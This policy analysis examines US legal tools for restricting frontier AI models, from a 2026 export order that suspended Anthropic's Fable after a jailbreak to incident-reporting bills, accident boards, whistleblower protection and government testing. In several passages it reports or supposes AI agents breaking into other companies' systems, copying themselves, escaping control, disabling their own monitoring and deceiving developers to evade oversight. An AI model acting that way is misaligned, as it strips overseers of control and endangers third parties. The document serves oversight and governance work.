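Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required the company to get a license before sending either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving it to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, but gave no supporting facts. This reason also fits the jailbreak poorly, because American criminals could have used the technique as easily as foreign spies.

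The order did not mention American users inside the United States, but they lost access because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. Under the export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so location alone does not show whether a user is one. A user in Ohio may be there on a student visa. To block only foreign persons, Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship or immigration status of every customer, and of every employee of every business customer, on a Friday night. It switched both models off for everyone instead. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

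On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 15, Anthropic's technical staff met at the Commerce Department with officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On June 18, Obernolte and three other House members, two Democrats and a Republican, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

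On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the suspension with a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to US organizations, named in an annex, that run or defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable, the model that ordinary customers used, remained suspended.

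A third letter on June 30 lifted the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases for Mythos and Fable, the two models the order covered, and also for "future models" (Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*).

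Anthropic also added a classifier, a program that screens requests, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also made Fable refuse more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* states that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If this accurately reflects CAISI's view, it weakens the case for the recall, because Lutnick had acted on the basis of the old safeguards. But this is Anthropic's account, and the government has not published its evaluation.

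### How export law reached users inside the country

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch control exports of "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The law is permanent and requires no declared emergency. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements it through the Export Administration Regulations, which list controlled items and forbid certain sales to certain buyers. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, which is far heavier than the penalties in the Defense Production Act.

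Two features of the regulations made the June order possible. The first is the "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to an Iranian colleague in the same office, the law treats her as having exported it to Iran. The rule exists because people can take technical knowledge out of the country with them, and it gives an export agency some power over what happens inside American offices and laboratories.

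The other is the "is informed" letter. BIS normally publishes changes to its rules, but it may also privately inform a single company, with immediate effect, that it needs a license for a particular transaction. BIS has sent such letters to chipmakers, including Nvidia in 2025, about sales to China. Those letters usually concerned particular products and buyers, while Lutnick's covered every foreign person.

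He cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The section helps the government in one respect, because it lists informing a person that a license is required as an example of an interim control. But it also requires the technology to have first gone through an identification process that involves several agencies and public comment. The House members asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

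The second ground was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk. But it calls using a rule about named countries to restrict nationals of other countries, such as Canada and Japan, unprecedented.

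### Is using a model an export?

Even if both grounds are valid, the order still had to concern an export. Fable's customers never received a copy of the model. They sent prompts to Anthropic's computers and got answers back. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

| The supposed export | Why it might count | The difficulty |
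|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so they are the technology itself | They never leave the developer's servers, so the control reaches foreign employees who handle them but no customers |
| The model's answers | "Technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working exploit code might qualify | The letter named two models and did not identify any type of answer or any controlled item |
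| Access to the running model | Foreign users can extract some of a model's abilities by questioning it | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service, outside export control |

Only the last of the three theories is broad enough to support what Lutnick ordered, and it is the weakest. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as not an export, and the cloud industry has relied on those opinions since. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and that BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone is not a release. Fable users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

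The government's best answer is distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce part of the model, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. In response, the Harvard essay compares models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude finished programs from the deemed export rule. That seems the better reading of the current text, but it leaves a security problem unsolved, because a rule written for blueprints and source code does little to prevent someone from stealing a model's capabilities by questioning it.

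The answers theory is more promising as a basis for a narrower order. BIS could require a license before a developer lets foreign users obtain working exploit code for a listed kind of target. Such an order would leave Fable available for ordinary tasks, such as help with a spreadsheet, provided its filters worked. The dispute between Anthropic and the government was over whether they did.

### Why no judge settled it

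A company that thinks a federal agency has overstepped usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges set aside arbitrary or unlawful decisions. Congress exempted functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's provisions on judicial review and from its requirement of public comment on new rules. A challenger can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, or that the agency acted so far outside its powers that a court must step in. The second argument rarely works, and Justice Kavanaugh compared it to a Hail Mary pass in a 2025 case about nuclear waste.

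Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) gave another reason for caution, which is that courts tend to defer to the government on national security. It argued that legal commentators had been too confident in the spring that Anthropic's supply chain designation would fail as soon as a judge reviewed it. The September appeals court ruling on one of the designations has since borne this out.

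The challenge that reached court came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable. Legion sued on June 23 to have the directive struck down, arguing, among other things, that it exceeded the government's powers under the export statute. A week later the government lifted the order and Legion dropped the case (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so no court has ruled on whether access to a model is an export. BIS could send the same letter to another developer, and if it again withdrew the letter within three weeks, a court might again never decide the question.

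### IEEPA: more reach over services, and a gap for information

The main alternative is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Congress's previous export statute lapsed in 2001, and for 17 years presidents kept the export regulations in force by declaring an emergency under IEEPA and renewing the declaration each year. IEEPA is also the basis for most US economic sanctions.

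To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president may then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The words "regulate" and "transactions" look broad but have limits, and in 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorize tariffs.

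For AI, IEEPA has one clear advantage over export controls because it covers dealings as well as things. A subscription is a dealing, so the government can restrict it without deciding whether technology was released. The Treasury Department already uses the Act to bar the supply of certain cloud-based services to Russia. If a foreign hacking group were paying for access to an American model, the president could forbid the developer to serve it through an order much like an ordinary sanction.

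A worldwide ban on foreign users would be harder to defend. The president would need to explain how ordinary subscriptions in countries such as Denmark formed part of a foreign threat. He would also face the exemption for "informational materials", which prevents the president from using IEEPA to regulate the import or export of things like books, films and news feeds. In 2020 judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under the Act, partly because of this exemption, and in 2024 Congress passed a separate statute covering the app.

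It is unclear whether a model's answers are informational materials. An essay on Danish tax law looks like one, but the Treasury's sanctions rules generally protect only material that already exists at the time of the transaction, and a model writes its answers on request. The government could argue that the customer is buying a made-to-order service, and a challenger could reply that a book is still protected when it is printed to order. Legion made a version of the informational materials argument in its complaint.

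Presidents have also used IEEPA to seek information from cloud companies. On his last full day in office in January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring companies that rent out computing power to verify their foreign customers' identities. He relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for hacking. The department proposed rules for both duties in January 2024 but had not finished them a year later, when Trump revoked Biden's order and left his own 2021 order in place.

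Those rules would help the government notice a foreign group training a dangerous model on rented American computers. But they were aimed at companies that rent out raw computing power, so they probably would not have required Anthropic to check the nationality of people chatting with Fable. They also would not have covered American customers.

The president can also use IEEPA to restrict technology entering the country. Under an emergency Trump declared in 2019, the Commerce Department can block foreign adversaries' information technology from the US market, and in 2024 it used this power to ban sales of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program. The same power could plausibly keep a Chinese company's AI service out of American power plants, but it is a poor basis for restricting an American company's own model.

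### Dangers that neither law reaches

Both laws depend on a foreign connection. Many of the accidents that worry AI researchers have none, or have one only by chance.

Suppose a developer whose staff are all US citizens uses an unreleased model internally to help design the next one, and the model begins copying itself onto other computers in Virginia. There is no export to license, because nothing has left the country and no foreigner has had access. There is also no foreign threat on which to base an IEEPA emergency. If some of the staff were foreign nationals, BIS could bar them from the work, but their American colleagues could continue.

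Suppose a utility in Georgia lets a model manage part of its grid, and the model causes a blackout that kills 60 people. That could meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk if the model had escaped its operator's control. Every party would be American. The July attack on Hugging Face raised a similar difficulty, because barring foreign customers from OpenAI's models would not have stopped agents already loose on the company's own systems.

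These laws also can't be used to keep a model from an American terrorist. In June the government blocked such people from Fable only because Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by citizenship. A developer that had already verified its customers' citizenship could have fully complied with Lutnick's letter while leaving a jailbroken model available to everyone in the country with a US passport. As developers get better at checking identity, export orders will become less effective at shutting off a model for everyone.

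Export controls are less effective for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The export regulations generally do not cover technology or software that a company has published without restrictions. Even if they did, a license requirement could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded. An export order can delay a release or stop a service, so it is most useful against companies like Anthropic that keep their models on their own servers.

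### The argument over the June order

The strongest point in the order's favor is that it worked quickly. Officials believed a public model had a serious security hole, and the model was offline by the end of the evening. A new regulation would have taken months. The private letter also let the government act without publishing a description of the jailbreak that others could try, though Bloomberg had obtained and published the letter by June 16. Fable returned less than three weeks after it went offline, with a safeguard against the technique that had worried officials.

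Supporters can also argue that Lutnick used a law Congress had passed, which puts him in a stronger position than Truman in the steel case. Rozenshtein, who thought the Pentagon's supply chain case against Anthropic was legally dubious, called the framework behind the June letter "facially plausible". According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said letters of this kind were not subject to the export licensing process, which includes review by the State, Defense and Energy departments.

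Critics object mainly that the Commerce Department judged the danger, chose the remedy and decided when the remedy would end. Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect and received no written account of the evidence against it. The department had also published no standard from which other developers could learn how weak a guardrail had to be before the government withdrew their model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that the process was a serious failure even if the decision was right, because the government was apparently caught by surprise and had to improvise with a law designed for other purposes.

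Without a standard, it was hard to rule out favoritism. The administration had spent the spring trying to drive Anthropic out of government work, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. A Cato Institute commentary pointed out that if the danger justified the order, the government should have restricted those models as well. The administration could respond that only Fable had a demonstrated jailbreak of this kind. Officials could have tested that by trying Amazon's technique on other companies' models, and the House members asked whether they had. This does not prove that Lutnick acted from spite, but a published test applied to every developer would have made the suspicion much easier to answer.

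The suspension also hurt defenders, who use the same models to find flaws before attackers do and lost access overnight. In a piece for Transformer, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight argued that the recall had not improved safety. The public evidence does not support so strong a claim, because it does not show how much harm the jailbreak could have done. Still, Lutnick's decision to restore Mythos first to organizations that protect critical infrastructure suggests that the government also recognized the harm to defenders.

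The order changed how other companies saw the voluntary framework. On June 26, the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had received no export order, but the White House had asked it to limit the release this way. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the framework. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers." A company that expects a letter like Lutnick's if it refuses a request has little reason to refuse, even if a court might eventually rule against the letter.

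### Connecting export powers to an AI statute

The narrowest proposal is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items. Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now, since Congress would not need to grant a power BIS already had. Enacting the bill would remove the largest legal doubt about the order but not the other objections, because BIS could still act by private letter, without a hearing or a public standard, and with the same protection from judicial review.

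BIS could fix part of this without Congress. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that it publish the technical thresholds that concern it, using a temporary category on its control list meant for new technologies it has not yet classified. Developers could then check their models against the thresholds before release. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security." He has a point in that rules can lag behind the technology, and a threshold published in June might miss an ability that nobody had thought of until August. BIS could keep the emergency letter for such cases and require itself to follow each letter with a public rule.

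Rozenshtein wants Congress to go further and create a framework for frontier models with "meaningful standards and a defined process". Anthropic's position is similar. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for mandatory third-party testing and for the government to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favoritism. The company repeated the argument while complying with the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation also accepted that the government might sometimes need to block a model but wanted a consistent process for doing so.

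Congress would still have to specify in such a statute what happens to export controls. The FRONTIER Act's bar on other federal restrictions applies only to restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's stated reason was diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary might give the same reason to get around the bar.

Congress could instead split the authority between an AI statute and export law. The AI statute would set one test for dangerous capabilities, require technical evidence from CAISI or another evaluator, and govern any order that cut off Americans' access to a model. Export law would apply the same findings to foreign access and could treat Canada differently from Russia. If BIS needed to act before the evaluation was complete, it could issue a short interim order. The main objection is that two sets of rules would give developers more to comply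 with and officials more to argue about during an emergency. But the government could not use a restriction on foreigners to shut off a model at home, and it would not need to, because the AI statute would give it a domestic power with its own conditions.

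## Requiring developers to report and investigating incidents

In June 2026, officials learned about the Fable jailbreak from Amazon. In July, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruder was an agent built on its models. No federal law required either developer to tell the government anything. Officials can't use an emergency power well without knowing what is happening inside a few private companies, so most proposals for Congress include a duty to report.

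### What the government needs to know

To judge whether a model is dangerous, officials would need the developer's test results, including results with the safeguards switched off. They would need the developer's training plans, because finding testers and warning grid operators takes months. They would also need information about models the developer uses only internally, which may be more capable than any it sells.

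Developers should give notice immediately if someone steals a model's weights or a model escapes their control. A thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and an escaped model may attack other companies that don't know where the attack is coming from.

While Biden's order on AI was still in force, the Georgetown University research center CSET (2024) argued for putting reporting duties in a statute. Experts disagreed about how soon severe risks would appear, if at all, and CSET saw reporting as a way to hedge. Companies would lose little by reporting the results of tests they were probably running anyway, and the government would have a warning if the risks did appear. CSET added that a warning helps little if the government can't respond.

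Requiring developers to publish information is the lighter alternative, and several states already do so. But a company can comply without revealing much. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which met California's requirement with a framework that describes its practices in cursory, general terms. The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary for AI security set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which should help.

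Better documents would still leave gaps. The bill requires a developer to publish a report on a model only when it releases the model, so it doesn't have to report on models it keeps in-house. The report must include the results of risk assessments done under the developer's framework, but developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework and could leave that part blank. Some facts are also unsafe to publish, such as exactly how a model got into a power company's network, and the bill lets developers redact them from the public version. A requirement to publish is also more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge over compelled speech than a requirement to report confidentially.

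### What the FRONTIER Act would make developers report

The U.S. House of Representatives bill combines public documents with confidential reports to the under secretary.

| Report | Who files it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | Every frontier developer | Before or at release | The public; the under secretary also gets an unredacted copy |
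| Critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred | The under secretary, and any state attorney general who opts in |
| Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours of discovery | A law enforcement agency with jurisdiction |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large and very large developers | Every three months, unless the under secretary agrees to another schedule | The under secretary, and any state attorney general who opts in |

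A critical safety incident is any of four things:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or someone altering or stealing them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

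Only the second requires that anyone was hurt or anything damaged. The bill does not define "loss of control", but an agent that breaks out of its test environment and attacks another company would very likely count as one. The exception for tests applies only to deception.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, might not cover such a case. It gives companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), covers only systems offered to third parties, and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

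The June draft of the Great American AI Act also gave developers 15 days to report. An escaped model can do a lot of damage in that time, so the change to 72 hours is one of the more useful revisions. But the 72 hours start only when the developer has reason to believe something went wrong. The requirement would not have made OpenAI report before the company suspected its own agents, and a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time than one that monitors them well.

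The under secretary must review every report from a developer and let only staff who need the information see it. But the bill sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the under secretary to pass an alarming report to the secretary of commerce, who alone can issue an emergency order. The bill also doesn't name the FBI or any other agency to receive the 24-hour report, so it could go to a local police department.

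A developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. The US attorney general or a state attorney general who has opted in can sue to collect it.

By January 1, 2028, and every year after, the under secretary must report to Congress and the president on the incidents reviewed. The under secretary must anonymize and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety. With so few developers, these limits could reduce the report to little more than a count. If Congress learned that three models had escaped control but not how, it would have little basis for changing the law. The bill allows a classified annex when the secretary notifies Congress of an emergency order, and an annex would work here too.

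Biden's proposed rule would have required developers to report large training runs planned for the next six months. The FRONTIER Act would not require them to report any training plans, so a developer could train a far more capable model without telling anyone in advance. Two other proposals would partly fill this gap. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would give the National Security Agency information about a model's training, safety tests and deployment plans before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The SAFE AI Act would make companies disclose how they use AI to do AI research, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

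### Who could investigate a report?

Critics of the FRONTIER Act say that it lets the government receive reports but not investigate them. They are right that nothing in the text lets officials subpoena documents, question engineers or inspect data centers.

The government can in effect investigate very large developers through their independent verification organizations (IVOs), though only once it has licensed one, so the claim that there is no investigative power of any kind goes too far. After an incident, the under secretary can order one of these developers to get a new assessment from its IVO. The IVO has a right of access to the developer's records, systems and staff, and a developer that refuses can be fined up to $1 million a day. The under secretary and the attorney general can then demand the IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials.

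The bill requires much less of other developers. A large developer must show the under secretary its annual compliance audit on request. One clause limits that access to a redacted copy, but another requires the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, a contradiction Congress should fix.

A developer in the lowest tier only has to submit the incident report. The bill requires the report to give the date, explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident, and state whether the event involved internal use. The under secretary can require "any additional information" by regulation, which is the most promising route to better reports. A regulation could require a timeline, the instructions the model was following and an account of which safeguards failed. But the under secretary would have to anticipate the questions when writing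 the regulation, and a developer could argue that a rule about the contents of a report does not give officials a right to search its files.

If a model escaped from such a developer, the company could file a report that met every requirement and then decline to answer follow-up questions. The attorney general could get documents through a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to claim that the company had broken the law. The Commerce Department could also try a subpoena under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but no court has ruled on how far that power extends to AI.

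### The 2022 cyber reporting law

Congress has already passed an incident reporting law backed by subpoena power. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in fields such as energy, finance and health care to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS. They must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. They must also send updates and preserve relevant data. The FRONTIER Act lets developers amend their reports but doesn't require them to do so, or to keep logs of what a model did.

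If CISA's director has reason to believe a company failed to report an incident, the director first asks the company for information. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the matter to the attorney general, who can ask a federal court to enforce it. The judge can punish further refusal as contempt.

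If a company reports on time, the public can't obtain its report under freedom of information laws, nobody can sue the company for filing it, and plaintiffs can't use it as evidence. Government agencies generally can't regulate the company using information they have only because of the report. But if CISA has to subpoena the information, it can share it with regulators and prosecutors, which gives companies a reason to report before they are subpoenaed.

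Copying this law for AI would not be enough. CISA can use the subpoena to learn whether an incident happened and to get the facts the company should have reported, but not for a general inquiry into why it happened. The law also requires the victim to report. In July the victim was Hugging Face, but OpenAI had the records that could explain the agents' behavior. An AI version would need to let investigators ask the developer what its agents had been told to do, who was watching them and whether anyone had missed a warning.

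The cyber law has also been slow to take effect. Four years after Congress passed it, the law had not yet required any reports, because the duty to report starts only when a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and had until October 2025 to finish it, but missed that deadline and moved its target to May 2026.

The FRONTIER Act could run into a similar problem. It defines incidents in the statute, which saves time, but developers must report through a mechanism that the under secretary has 180 days to set up. If the under secretary is late, developers will have nowhere to report. Congress could avoid this by naming an existing office, such as CAISI, to take reports until the mechanism is ready.

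### Two models for an accident board

An office that collects reports may not be the best one to investigate why a model escaped, especially if the office's own rules were part of the problem. In transportation, Congress gave accident investigations to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which it created in 1966 and made fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1974. The board's investigators can enter an accident site, inspect records, and subpoena witnesses and documents.

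The NTSB recommends changes but can't fine or regulate anyone. The secretary of transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days. People suing over a crash can't use the board's report as evidence, which gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to fight its conclusions. Those companies also lend investigators their own experts, who often understand the aircraft best. Investigators of AI incidents would need similar help, since few people outside a developer understand how its training and monitoring systems work.

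The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to investigate cyber incidents without a statute. DHS set it up in February 2022 under an executive order from Biden, with members from federal agencies and private technology companies. It had no subpoena power, so it depended on cooperation. Even so, the board concluded in a 2024 report that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from breaking into its systems and reading US officials' email, and it criticized the company's security culture.

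In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members by memo while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecommunications companies. A memo was enough to end the board because Congress had never required it to exist. A statute gives a board only partial protection. Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, but the NTSB kept its duties, staff and subpoena power.

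On November 18, Reps. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would sit within CISA, have no power to regulate and assign no civil or criminal liability. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would follow published selection criteria, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

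The board would review major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. That scope suits the Hugging Face attack but is poorly suited to an incident in which a model helped someone make a pathogen. Congress could widen the scope to all four kinds of critical safety incident in the FRONTIER Act. Congress would also need to give the board subpoena power, or the board would depend on voluntary cooperation, as the last one did.

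The main objection to an accident board for AI is that it would be too slow. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) often takes more than a year to complete an investigation, and in that time an AI developer may have replaced the model involved. But the NTSB usually publishes preliminary findings within about a month and can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes. An AI board could do the same, and the causes it found, such as weak monitoring, might well persist after the model was replaced.

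### Protecting employees who report lawful dangers

Suppose an engineer learns that her company will keep using a model internally even though the model disabled its own monitoring in a test. Because the test was designed to bring out deception, the result may not count as an incident the company must report, and no federal law forbids the company to keep using the model. The FRONTIER Act would let her warn the under secretary confidentially through an incident channel open to the public. But the under secretary wouldn't have to review reports from the public, and the bill wouldn't stop her employer from firing her for making one.

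The June draft had a whistleblower section, but it would not have helped her because it protected only people who reported a violation of federal law. Bullock calls this a serious defect, since state laws already protect such reports and AI development can be dangerous without being illegal.

He prefers the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Sen. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025. It would also protect someone who tells an appropriate government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe what they report, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). California's law offers similar protection, but only to employees whose work involves assessing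 or managing these risks.

Judges have decades of cases to draw on in deciding what counts as a "danger", because a 1978 law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Employers could still object that the term is a matter of opinion, and that a disgruntled employee could use the law to hand over company secrets. Congress could protect reports to an agency without protecting someone who gives the same files to a competitor.

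The bill has support in both parties but has not passed. Grassley tried to pass the Senate version by unanimous consent in late September 2026, which any one senator can block, and it is still pending. Obernolte sponsors the House version, which was introduced in May 2025 and has not had a committee markup. It is odd, then, that his FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. Adding Grassley's language would be one of the easier fixes to that act.

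### Trade secrets, leaks and too many reports

Developers have good reason to worry about their incident reports becoming public, because a description of how a model escaped might show rivals how the developer trains and monitors its agents. The FRONTIER Act exempts IVO assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, but not incident reports. Many incident reports would probably stay secret anyway, because existing law protects confidential business information. But developers will write franker reports if they don't have to guess whether they will be released, so Congress could copy the express exemption in the 2022 cyber law.

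Leaks are harder to prevent. A government file on the weaknesses of every leading model would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The FRONTIER Act increases the risk by letting every state attorney general opt in to receive reports, so that a state could enforce the law when the federal administration is unwilling to. Congress could keep most of that benefit by sending states only a notice of each incident and leaving the technical details with the federal government. For the most sensitive material, investigators could read the records on the developer's premises. The bill already allows developers to impose that condition on their auditors.

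Leaving "loss of control" undefined could also lead developers to report too much. Penalties of up to $1 million a day might lead a cautious lawyer to report every agent that opened a file it wasn't supposed to. The burden would be far smaller than under the cyber law, which CISA estimated would cover more than 300,000 organizations, but a small office could still miss a serious incident among hundreds of trivial ones.

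Congress could require a report within 72 hours when a model reaches systems outside the developer's control or resists an attempt to stop it, and let developers report minor escapes in a periodic log. The log has a precedent in aviation, where NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976 and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. Similar leniency would give developers less reason to avoid looking for incidents.

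Opponents of new duties say the government should first use existing laws. At a House Oversight hearing on December 2, Rep. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the laws against fraud and theft. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that argues for lighter regulation, called for more action from the Federal Trade Commission. He said the Hugging Face incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions", and that the law can hold companies responsible for careless ones.

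Existing law provides some investigative power. The commission can demand documents when it investigates deceptive business practices, and prosecutors can use a grand jury. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and the incoming Democratic majority plans to. But investigators have to hear about an incident before they can look into it. The computer fraud law is also a poor fit for many of these cases, because it requires intent and often no person told the agent to break in.

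Burlison also doubted that a regulation could keep up with AI if it took two or three years to develop. The history of the cyber law suggests he is right to worry. But Bullock sees this slowness as a reason to start now, because the government can't build technical expertise in the middle of a crisis.

The AI developer Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft bill that would require major safety incidents to be reported to the Commerce Department and would protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, so a developer that backed it would give up some secrecy in return for a single set of rules.

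## Government testing and licensed independent evaluators

Testing can find dangers that a developer missed, while an incident report covers only what the developer already knows. For now, officials depend on testing agreements that companies are free to leave. Congress could order testing by a federal department, give CAISI a permanent legal basis and a larger budget, or license private evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act would.

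### What the executive branch has built

| Arrangement | What it can demand of a developer | Who pays | What the next president could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | Only what the developer has agreed to | The Commerce Department | The agreements, and the center itself |
| The June 2026 executive order | Nothing | Agencies, from money they already have | All of it, by signing another order |
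| The September White House accord | Nothing | The companies | Only the government's support, since the promises are the companies' own |
| The Super Intelligence Force | Nothing, though its members keep their own agencies' powers | Presumably its members' agencies | All of it |

CAISI has the longest testing record. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give its testers a version of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so they can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

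According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, bringing the number of participating developers to five. Meta was not among them. Companies can also choose to work with a foreign government's testers. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

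The center's leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic equity to run it. The administration pushed him out after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall replaced him.

The day before CAISI announced the May agreements, news reports said the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release. Trump called off the first signing of the order because he didn't want to slow innovation, and the version he signed on June 2 was voluntary. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license or permit.

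That order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the central technical decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified government networks. The director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

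Because the benchmark measures hacking, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at virology could fall outside the program. This is a practical concern, since Anthropic reported in September that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. CAISI does test for biological and chemical risks, but only through its separate agreements.

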